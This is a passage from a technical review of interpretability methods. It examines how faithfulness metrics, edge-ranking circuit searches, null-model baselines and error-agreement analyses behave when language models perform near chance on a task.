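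Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose one group of features contributes +5 and another contributes −4.9. The model's response is then only 0.1, and a circuit that contains just the first group has an F of 50. A model could plausibly end up near chance because strong mechanisms nearly cancel each other. F would then be close to useless, but reporting m_C, m_M and m_0 separately would show that the circuit's response is large and the full model's is small.

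Hanna and Mueller's best evidence for their features comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on F. Changing the features that detect subjects and objects reversed the model's preference, both on the original sentences and on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of the same type. Changing random features had little effect.

### Comparing output distributions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's. It is 0 when they are identical, can be computed without a correct answer, and doesn't divide by the model's response. But Wu and colleagues got infinite values for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some very small probabilities to zero.

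The more serious problem is that a circuit can easily match a model whose output barely depends on the prompt. An empty circuit, with every edge ablated, gives the model's output for the corrupted prompt. In model A, this is also the output for the clean prompt, so the empty circuit has a KL divergence of exactly 0. A search that minimised both divergence and circuit size would correctly return the empty circuit for A. But a search required to return 1% of the edges would produce a circuit with a perfect score regardless of which edges it contained.

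The table shows what an empty circuit would score for three models that choose only between "true" and "false". The last column gives 1 minus the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 1 is a perfect match. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses this score to compare circuits across tasks because, unlike KL divergence, it has an upper limit.

| Model | Score on true and false statements | Response | Empty circuit: F | Empty circuit: KL divergence | Empty circuit: bounded score |
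|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | +3, +1 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| A model that does the task well | +4, −4 | 8 | 0 | 3.86 | 0.13 |

Model D is the most worrying case because its empty circuit has a bounded score of 0.93, even though it has lost everything that distinguishes true statements from false ones. F is correctly 0 for this circuit. Ablating with the average over true and false statements instead of the corrupted prompt would raise the bounded score to 0.98. A researcher who found a circuit with a score of 0.95 for D might think it was excellent, when it is hardly better than the empty circuit.

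In an experiment by Mondorf and colleagues, high similarity hid a failure. They trained a model of about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols and found a circuit for each operation. "Copy" repeats the string unchanged, and "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols. On the swap task, the copy circuit averaged 0.64 over the whole output but only 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks have different answers, so most of its apparent success came from symbols that are the same in both.

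When researchers compare probabilities over a whole vocabulary, a circuit can also get credit for giving a high probability to names in general, or for matching the usual form of an answer, without contributing to the choice between two names. Restricting the comparison to the possible answers removes this credit, but it doesn't solve the empty-circuit problem, which occurs in the table even with only two answers.

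Studies that use a divergence should therefore report the empty circuit's score next to the circuit's own. For model D, a KL divergence of 0.02 would be impressive because the empty circuit has 0.22. Reporting both numbers is safer than combining them into one figure, such as the share of the empty circuit's divergence that the circuit removes, because that ratio would also have a denominator near zero when the model's response is weak.

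When a study has no score for the empty circuit, the score of a very small circuit can serve as a rough substitute. When Mondorf and colleagues penalised size heavily, the circuit for copying kept about 2% of the activations and its score fell to 0.23. A nearly empty circuit therefore does poorly on that task, so their usual scores of over 0.9 are informative. This makes sense because copying depends entirely on the input.

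Low accuracy alone doesn't make divergence unsuitable. Mondorf and colleagues also tested their method on small networks compiled from hand-written programs, whose true circuits were known. One network was supposed to repeat the last symbol of a string and got only 42% right, yet the method found a circuit that fully reproduced its output. They don't give the chance level, so 42% may not be near chance, but the network had a definite mechanism and the method could find it despite the errors.

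### Answer agreement and accuracy drops

Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model choose the same answer. It is easy to understand and counts the model's mistakes as behaviour to explain. But near chance, many of the model's answers can be near-ties, where a tiny error in the circuit's score changes the answer. Suppose the model's margins (the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the circuit reproduces them with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5. If the margins average 2.33, which corresponds to 99% accuracy, the circuit agrees with the model on about 99% of prompts. If they average 0, it agrees on only about 85%, even though it reproduces the margins equally well in both cases.

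Agreement can also overrate a circuit. Models A and D always answer "true", so an empty circuit that always answers "true" agrees with them on every prompt, even though it has lost all of D's signal. If a model answers "true" 80% of the time, the same empty circuit gets 80% agreement. As with divergence, a circuit's agreement needs to be compared with the empty circuit's. Reporting agreement separately for small and large margins would also show whether most disagreements are near-ties.

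Necessity tests that measure the drop in accuracy can understate a circuit's importance in a weak model, a problem called a floor effect. On a balanced task with two fixed options, a model at 100% can lose 50 points before it reaches chance, but a model at 57% can lose only 7. Removing a circuit that accounts for all of the weak model's ability would therefore lower accuracy by 7 points, while removing one that accounts for only a fifth of the strong model's would lower it by 10. Averages over many tasks have the same bias, because a task near chance can contribute only a small drop.

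Small drops are also hard to measure. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two independent accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A drop of the full 7 points would be detectable, but a drop of half that would be within ordinary sampling error. Using the same prompts before and after the ablation reduces this error if most answers stay the same, but answers change easily when the model scores the options almost equally.

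Letting the model answer with any word in its vocabulary, as Li and Subramani did, removes the 50% floor but makes a drop in accuracy harder to interpret. If Gemma's instruct version fell from 57% to 30% on Boolean Logic, it would probably have stopped answering "true" or "false" on many prompts. That would show that the ablation disrupted the form of its answers, but not necessarily that it removed a mechanism for logic.

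In model D, accuracy can give the wrong result. Ablating the part that distinguishes true from false leaves a score of +2 on every input, so accuracy stays at 50% and the part appears unnecessary. Ablating the part that holds the bias raises accuracy to 100%. The difference between clean and corrupted scores gives the right answer in both cases. It falls from 2 to 0 when the first part is ablated and stays at 2 when the second is.

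Other measures of necessity can hit a floor too. Wu and Barez removed each circuit and measured the NDF of what was left. The scores were low and close to those of random circuits for every search method, including methods whose circuits did badly on their own. Wu and Barez take the low scores as support for the necessity of their circuits, but this is weak evidence for any particular circuit because nearly every circuit passes the test. For the same reason, the test can't show which circuits are good.

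### Why a search finds edges in noise

A search that keeps a fixed number of edges returns a circuit even when every score is noise, and its top edges can look convincing. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges affected the metric, and their average scores were only independent, normally distributed noise of equal size, the highest-scoring edge would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. The top 1%, about 325 edges, would all be more than 2.6 standard errors from zero, and any one of them would look significant if tested alone. In a real model, some edges have noisier scores than others, and the noisiest tend to rank highest.

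Adding prompts shrinks these scores, but the list will still contain edges. A fixed threshold, like the effect of 0.1 that Hanna and Mueller required of each feature, can leave the list empty. The threshold still has to be well above the noise, which depends on the number of prompts. A separate check is whether the same edges rank highest with new prompts.

Wu and Barez's single-prompt results suggest that this noise matters in practice. An edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a non-zero gradient, and therefore a non-zero score. Averaging over prompts usually reduces the effect of such edges. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a circuit found on one IOI prompt recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit found by averaging over the dataset recovered roughly 65% of its performance overall. On the astronomy questions, single-prompt circuits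 from EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to beat randomly chosen ones. Calculating the gradients at more points between the two prompts didn't help.

Edge scores are also mathematically linked to the denominator of F. Wu and colleagues used conductance, a variant of the EAP-IG score that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. For any set of edges that together carry everything the output depends on, with none upstream of another, the conductance scores add up to the model's response. If the response is zero, either all those scores are zero or the positive and negative ones cancel. Ranking edges by absolute value doesn't show which is the case, since large opposing scores and tiny random ones both produce a list of top edges. Reporting the scores themselves would distinguish the two.

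Effects can also cancel between prompts. When the metric is the correct answer minus the wrong one, the detector of "not" in model C has an effect of +4 on some prompts and −4 on others. These average 0, so the detector ranks below an edge that contributes +0.1 every time. Taking absolute values before averaging would keep the detector, but noise would no longer average out. An edge with pure noise of standard deviation 1 would score about 0.8 however many prompts there were, and would outrank a small but consistent effect.

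Changing the metric can help if the researcher has some idea what rule the model follows. If the metric is "true" minus "false" on every prompt, nothing cancels in model C. The same metric would hide model D's mechanism if half the pairs went from a true statement to a false one and half went the other way, because the effects of +2 and −2 would cancel. The metric for D has to be the correct answer minus the wrong one. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of model produced a near-chance score should run the search with both metrics.

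## Experiments on networks that cannot do the task

When a model scores near chance, researchers seldom know whether it has the ability, so they can't easily tell whether a circuit they find in it is a false positive. But they can test the method on a null model, a network or dataset built so that it cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for. The simplest null model is a network with random weights. If the method returns an equally convincing explanation for that network, such an explanation is also weak evidence about a trained model.

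In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, the researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would remove this result, but most of the false positives below are harder to remove.

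Researchers used null models in interpretability before they applied them to language models' mechanisms. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one check as randomising the network's weights and the other as training the network on shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

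### Mapping an algorithm onto an untrained model

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that they could match an algorithm for IOI almost perfectly to untrained language models. They used causal abstraction, which starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network, rather than searching for a circuit.

Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name, "Mary". If Mary were the giver, the order would be ABAB and the answer would be the second name. To test whether a network uses this variable, researchers run it on two prompts with different orders, then take the part of the internal state that supposedly holds the order from one run and insert it into the other. With ABAB inserted,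 the algorithm would answer "John" to the prompt above, and the test succeeds if the network does too. The success rate is called interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

Single neurons may not hold the order, so the researchers first train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the internal state into new coordinates. They choose half of these coordinates to represent the order, swap them, and convert the result back. The map can be linear or a neural network. Training adjusts the map until the network being studied gives the algorithm's answer after the swap, regardless of what it would have answered unaided.

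Sutter and colleagues trained these maps on a million interventions in Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to 100% in the untrained models of all four sizes. The 31M and 70M models don't learn IOI even with full training, so they are the study's closest examples of the near-chance case. The non-linear map could still be fitted to these two trained models, although less accurately than to their untrained versions.

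The 410M model begins to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Linear maps were much more informative, because their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take to suggest that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself.

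They found the same thing in a much smaller network with three layers of 16 units. Its task is to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%, but the most complex map exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain these results. It states that, with an unrestricted map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets a few conditions. One condition is that different inputs always lead to different internal states, so the map can recover the whole input. Another is that every possible output has an internal state that leads to it, so the map can write whichever state produces the algorithm's answer. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments succeeded on networks that did not.

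The theorem only establishes that a perfect map exists, and training may not find it. One algorithm for the small network just copies the first vector and does the rest in the last step. For this algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map didn't get above 55% even on its 1,280,000 training examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

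In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in training. The most useful result for circuit studies came when Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test. The non-linear map then failed on the untrained 410M model but still worked perfectly on the fully trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore revealed a false positive that new sentences alone had not. They ran this test on the 410M model, which learns IOI, so it's unclear whether new names would also reveal a false positive in a trained model that fails the task.

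### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in Hanna and Mueller's circuits, have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features at a time. Researchers often judge the features by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes what activates a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Accurate predictions suggest the feature has a clear meaning.

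Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared autoencoder features from trained and random Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random model: one with its original weights from before training, one with new random weights scaled to match the trained ones, and one with new random weights and the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token). As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 features from each.

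In the 6.9B model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the method did distinguish trained from random networks to some extent at that size. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which it worked better. One found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers, and another found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

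Features from random models can reflect real structure in language. Most language is sparse, since any particular word or concept appears in only a few places, and a random network can preserve much of this sparsity. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found that features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few. In the trained model, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Describing a feature as responding to the word "not" could therefore be simple and completely accurate without showing that the model had learned anything about negation.

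In a feature circuit from a weak model, a readable label on each feature is not evidence that the model uses those features for the task. The usual behavioural check doesn't help much in a random model either. It replaces the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text, relative to replacing them with zeros. Heap and colleagues say this ratio makes sense only for the trained model, because a random one predicts badly whatever the activations are.

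### A stricter baseline than guessing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each result with the results from many randomised networks, using the same method throughout. If *B* is the number of randomised networks and *r* of them score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

A researcher can compare the trained network with randomised networks on the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit. With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. For a circuit, the researcher would have to repeat the whole search in every randomised network, because applying the original circuit to random weights would not show how faithful a circuit the search could find there.

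The researchers tried the test on probes for three kinds of information, with 100 randomised networks each.

| Information | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Better in every layer | No significant difference in any layer |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better, especially in middle layers | Better only in middle layers |
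| Location of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Clearly better by the final layers |

A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and random layers can preserve that word well enough for a probe to detect it, so the sentiment results don't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For locations, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, while a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

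When a model is near chance, a probe's accuracy counts as a positive result only if it exceeds the accuracy of probes on randomised networks. A probe that predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy when the model itself gets 52% may have found a hidden ability, as in model D. But if probes on randomised networks also reach 70%, the probe has learned to predict the answer from the words in the prompt.

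A circuit that beats randomised networks may still not be the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is true, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. These networks performed their task without error, so poor performance doesn't explain the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the study also found incompatible explanations for random networks.

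### Finding a mechanism or constructing one

In the experiments on alignment maps and probes, researchers train the map or probe. A random network preserves a lot of information about its input, and a flexible enough map or probe can use that information to compute the answer. Most of the working mechanism is then in the map or probe rather than the network.

A method can construct a mechanism without adding new weights, just by choosing which existing connections to keep. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues showed this in large image-recognition networks with random weights. They left the weights unchanged and trained only a score for each connection, which determined whether to keep it. One of the resulting subnetworks classified photographs about as well as a smaller network with trained weights. The full random network couldn't classify them at all, so the ability came from the selection.

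Some circuit searches also train a mask that determines which parts of the model to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that optimises a mask over a model's edges by gradient descent. Its circuits in GPT-2 small were more faithful and performed better on the tasks than those from earlier methods. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) presents DiscoGP, which also masks individual weights. Both studies used trained models, so neither shows that its method builds circuits for abilities the model lacks. But there are about 2^2,600 ways to choose 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, which in principle is enough to encode arbitrary true/false answers to as many as 2,600 prompts. The real limit is lower because many of these circuits would behave alike.

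DiscoGP trains its mask to reproduce the model's own answers, right or wrong. If the model always answers "true", as model A does, this training would penalise a circuit that correctly answered "false" to half the prompts, whereas training on the correct answers would reward it. Training on the model's answers therefore doesn't favour circuits with an ability that the model lacks, although a circuit could still reach those answers in a different way from the model.

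When a circuit outperforms its model, the search may have constructed the ability rather than found it, but this isn't the only explanation. With zero ablation, a circuit in model D can outperform D just because the ablation removes D's bias. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking how the full model responds when a true statement replaces a false one. D's score already moves in the right direction every time. If only the circuit responds consistently, the search has probably constructed the ability.

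Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, report a case that is harder to classify. They trained only a transformer's embedding layers and left its internal layers random. The resulting models could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, recall associations and balance parentheses. They conclude that some of these abilities exist before training and only need suitably encoded inputs. Their conclusion is reasonable because an input embedding represents one token at a time and can't compare tokens, so the random layers must combine them. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues can perform more of the computation themselves, since they act on a state that already mixes information from across the prompt. Even so, a circuit found after training the embeddings would explain the modified network, and the original network would still fail the task.

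Methods such as EAP and EAP-IG have much less freedom, because they score each edge in the model as it is and keep the highest-scoring ones, without adjusting the combination to produce better answers. When there is no mechanism, they mostly rank noise, and the resulting circuit should do badly on new prompts. They can be unstable even when there is a mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuits that EAP found in a trained model, and that these circuits performed relatively poorly on the task.

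Ranking edges by signed score can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. Suppose every edge in GPT-2 small adds independent, normally distributed noise of equal size to the margin, so that the model has no ability. A researcher averages each edge's contribution over 1,000 prompts and keeps the 1% that help the correct answer most. The resulting circuit would get about 94% of those prompts right, because each of its 325 edges happened to help slightly more often than it hurt, and these small effects add up. On new prompts it would get 50%. If the researcher ranked by absolute value instead, the circuit would contain roughly as many harmful edges as helpful ones and would score about 50% on both sets. Edges in a real network aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but the example shows why, near chance, a circuit's accuracy on the prompts used to find it is very weak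 evidence of ability.

None of these studies ran an edge-ranking search such as EAP-IG on an untrained language model, or on a trained one with shuffled labels. The claim that such a search would return noise therefore rests on the mathematics and indirect evidence. The claim would be easy to test, since Pythia's untrained checkpoints are public.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent by reinforcement learning to search for circuits, acknowledges that a highly faithful circuit can still be an artefact of the reward. It checks whether the circuit contains components already identified for the behaviour, ablates the circuit, and compares it with random subgraphs. The first check is good for IOI, but nobody has identified components for most tasks a model barely performs, and the other two checks can't replace it. Comparing the circuit with random subgraphs of the same network shows whether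 the chosen edges matter, but not whether the network had the ability before the search.

### Why a weak model is not a random one

A trained model that scores near chance on one task has still learned a lot for other tasks. It may have heads that copy names, features that detect negation, and components that put the answer in the right form. A circuit search on the task it can't do may find these, and they could have large, repeatable effects on the output. The search would then have found a real circuit but attributed it to the wrong task, as in model C. This error is different from the one in a random network, where a search would return noise.

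Beating a random network is therefore too easy a test for a trained one. In the part-of-speech experiment, BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks because training had organised its representations of language. A trained model could pass for the same reason on a task it had never learned. The difference can also go the other way. Sutter and colleagues found it harder to fit their map to the 31M and 70M Pythia models after training than before, possibly because training had made the models' internal states more alike and so harder for the map to tell apart. A random network's result is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a method will find in a trained model that lacks the ability.

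*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists null models that preserve more of the trained network. A researcher can randomise only one block of layers, to test whether those layers contribute, or use an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint is a good comparison if the model could already write fluent text but had not begun to learn the task. It is less helpful if the final model is still near chance, because both versions may lack the ability or have it in the same weak form.

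Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network unchanged and removes only the connection between the prompts and the correct answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, includes a null of this kind. It shuffles the answer options separately for each training item and repeats the fit to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The shuffled data also contain many more distinct pairs of options than the original, which makes some comparisons easier to estimate, and the paper reports that the shuffling doesn't control for this difference.

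For an edge-ranking search, a researcher could swap the correct and wrong answers on a random half of the prompt pairs, rank the edges again, and compare the highest scores with the original ones. When the metric is a logit difference, swapping the answers only reverses the sign of each edge's score for that pair. The researcher can therefore reuse each pair's scores from the first search and do 100 shuffles without running the model again.

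With pairs that swap France for Italy, the edges that carry model D's signal would stand out, because their effects all point in the right direction with the true labels and nearly cancel with the shuffled ones. Model C's detector of "not" wouldn't stand out even with pairs that add "not", because its effects cancel with either set of labels. The test would still accept a circuit that responds to a word that is more common in true statements by chance, because shuffling the labels removes that correlation too. Only new prompts in which the word is equally common in true and false statements would rule out such a circuit.

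## What circuits explain on the prompts a model gets wrong

A model that scores 52% on a balanced two-way task gives almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so a circuit that explains its behaviour has to account for both. Most circuit studies don't check whether their circuits explain the errors. Some recent studies compare circuits with models on prompts the models get wrong. Others try to correct wrong answers by intervening inside the model, and treat success as a sign that the model had an ability it wasn't using. None of these studies was designed to test a model at chance, although a few of their cases come fairly close.

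### Agreement on right and wrong answers

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly and calculates answer agreement separately for each group. On prompts the model gets wrong, a circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer. The answers come from a fixed list, such as the two names in an IOI prompt.

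GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the original 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated searches (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning). Under mean ablation, these circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Guessing randomly between the two names would match half the errors. The circuits matched fewer because they usually gave the right answer where the model gave the wrong one. The 26-head circuit is therefore slightly more accurate than GPT-2 small, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%.

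High overall agreement can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a circuit that was always right would agree on 99.1% while reproducing none of the errors. Normalised faithfulness can hide the failure too, and is also high for this circuit, at 0.956.

All three searches minimised the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, instead of rewarding correct answers. But the model got only about 1% of the prompts wrong, so a circuit could score well without reproducing those errors. The other tasks are more informative because the models fail on them more often.

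| Task and model | Model's error rate | Circuit | Correct answers matched | Errors matched | Match expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.9% | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 50% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.9% | EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 50% |
| Docstring, four-layer transformer | 35% | 8 heads | 77.1% | 35.8% | 7% |
| Docstring, four-layer transformer | 35% | EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65.6% | 69.4% | 7% |
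| ARC Challenge, Gemma 2 2B | 40% | EAP-IG, 1% of edges | 80.3% | 54.4% | 25% |

In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. The 500-edge circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly better than its correct answers, so circuits don't always reproduce correct answers better than errors. A small gap between the two rates can also mean that the circuit reproduces correct answers poorly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of an average, the gap for the 8-head circuit shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

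Gemma 2 2B on ARC Challenge is the best-documented case of a weak model. It got 430 of the 1,119 prompts used in the search wrong (38.4%). Even with that many errors in the search, the circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors. However, Gemma is well above chance on this task, with about 60% of the test questions right (a normalised accuracy of about 0.46).

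Gemma's circuits score well on MIB's circuit-model distance, at 0.05, where 0 is a perfect match. The score is an average across circuit sizes that weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with 10% or more of the edges account for 90% of the weight. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit with 1% of the edges matches the model.

Qwen2.5 0.5B is a little weaker and gets 46% of the ARC Challenge test questions wrong. On 169 validation questions, a circuit with 2% of its edges gave the same answer as the full model on 59.3% of the questions the model got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues then added a separate constant to the circuit's score for each answer letter, which raised the figures to 70.3% and 62.8%. Either the circuit had lost the model's preference for certain letters, or the ablation had given it a preference that the model lacks.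 In both cases, much of the disagreement came from letter preferences rather than the content of the questions.

### How much is due to near-ties

A model's top two candidates tend to be closer in logits when its answer is wrong, so near-ties could account for some of the gap. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer for which the difference between the top two candidates was the same to within 0.1 logits.

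Pairing errors with correct answers that were equally close calls narrowed several of the gaps on ARC between how often a circuit matched the model's correct answers and how often it matched its errors. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but it matched only 46.7% of the paired correct answers, so it was no worse at reproducing errors than equally close correct answers. Gemma on ARC Easy still had gaps of 15 to 21 points for circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges. On IOI, the gap remained in every comparison, and the 26-head circuit matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

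Near-ties therefore explain part of the gap, and on some tasks most of it. Random inaccuracies in a circuit's scores should affect paired correct and wrong answers about equally, so a large gap that remains after matching suggests that the circuit favors the correct answer more than the model does. But matching can't account for errors that have no counterpart, and on subtraction only 20 of Llama's 56 errors had one.

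For a model at chance on a two-way task, the gap has a simple meaning. If the model's accuracy is *a*, and the circuit matches a share *A*ok of its correct answers and *A*err of its errors, the circuit's own accuracy is

*a* × *A*ok + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *A*err).

When *a* is 50%, the circuit's accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap between *A*ok and *A*err. If a circuit matched 80% of the model's correct answers and 54% of its errors, it would be 63% accurate, compared with 50% for the model. Near chance, a large gap therefore means that the circuit is better at the task than the model. The circuit could be using a signal that the rest of the model overrides, or the search could have constructed the ability. A circuit that answered at random would match half of each group, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a circuit is good either.

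Zhang and colleagues say that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's errors. They are right about circuits meant to do that, but a researcher could claim only that a circuit is the part of the model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The output of such a circuit should differ from the model's wherever something else determined the model's answer.

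### Recovering the errors

The simplest remedy is to give errors more weight in the circuit search. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, error agreement on IOI rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Per 1,000 prompts, the circuit matches the model on two or three more errors and about 76 fewer correct answers. In a model at 50% accuracy, the same percentage-point changes would raise overall agreement by about 10 points.

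Another remedy was to calculate the replacement activations from prompts the model gets wrong. This also reproduced more of the model's errors, but adding a constant to the wrong name's score did at least as well, with about the same drawbacks. So the improvement was not evidence that the circuit had captured why the model fails on particular prompts.

Adding components to the circuit worked much better. Starting with the 26-head IOI circuit, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of attention head and sentence position and restored 63. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model on those errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached 17% to 41% agreement on errors, and a constant push towards the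 wrong name reached 20% with the same loss of correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set for the search.

Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. In the original circuit, inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. The restored heads change the inhibition heads' output, partly depending on the object in the sentence. When they gave the restored heads information from a prompt that replaced the original object, such as "bone", with "snack", the circuit produced the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the inhibition heads' outputs fixed cancelled 68 of these corrections. Inserting the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit was enough to reproduce 120 of the errors.

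These errors come mostly from the heads that produce the right answers, when an irrelevant word disturbs them, rather than from a separate "wrong answer" mechanism. This is good evidence that a circuit can explain individual mistakes, but the explanation is large. The original circuit has 26 heads, and it took 63 additions to recover three quarters of the errors on fewer than 1% of prompts. If irrelevant details of wording determined most of a near-chance model's answers, a circuit that reproduced them would probably be too large to explain much.

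### Restoring the right answer

Some researchers ask whether a model that gives the wrong answer could have given the right one. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The researchers tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, and selected questions that a model got wrong despite answering each half correctly.

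Biran and colleagues' analysis of two-step questions suggested that models find the first answer in early layers and use it in later ones. If the first answer arrives too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second step. To test this, they introduced back-patching. They run the prompt and record the model's internal state at one position in a later layer. Then they run the same prompt again and insert the recorded state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passes through some of the layers a second time.

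Back-patching produced the right answer on 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had got wrong, depending on the model and the position. The criterion is generous, because a question counts as a success if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the answer, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. The attempts aren't independent, and the chance of producing "Yoko Ono" by accident may be much lower than that, so the result is probably not just luck. But the main results don't include a comparison with arbitrary patches, so they don't show how much of the success is luck. The models' previously correct answers all survived for at least one pair of layers, but this doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, because other pairs could still have changed those answers.

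This criterion would be useless for a task with two possible answers. An intervention that picked answers at random would correct about half of the errors, and ten independent attempts would correct 99.9% of them at least once. An intervention that reversed every answer would correct them all. For a near-chance model, researchers would have to choose the layers using separate prompts, intervene on those layers for every test prompt, and report the overall accuracy.

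Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, came closer to this design. They compared how three vision-language models do the same five tasks with images and with text, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list. The models were usually better with text. The internal representation of an image became more like that of the equivalent text only in later layers. The researchers therefore copied image representations from later layers back into earlier ones (back-patching), using the same layers for every prompt in a task.

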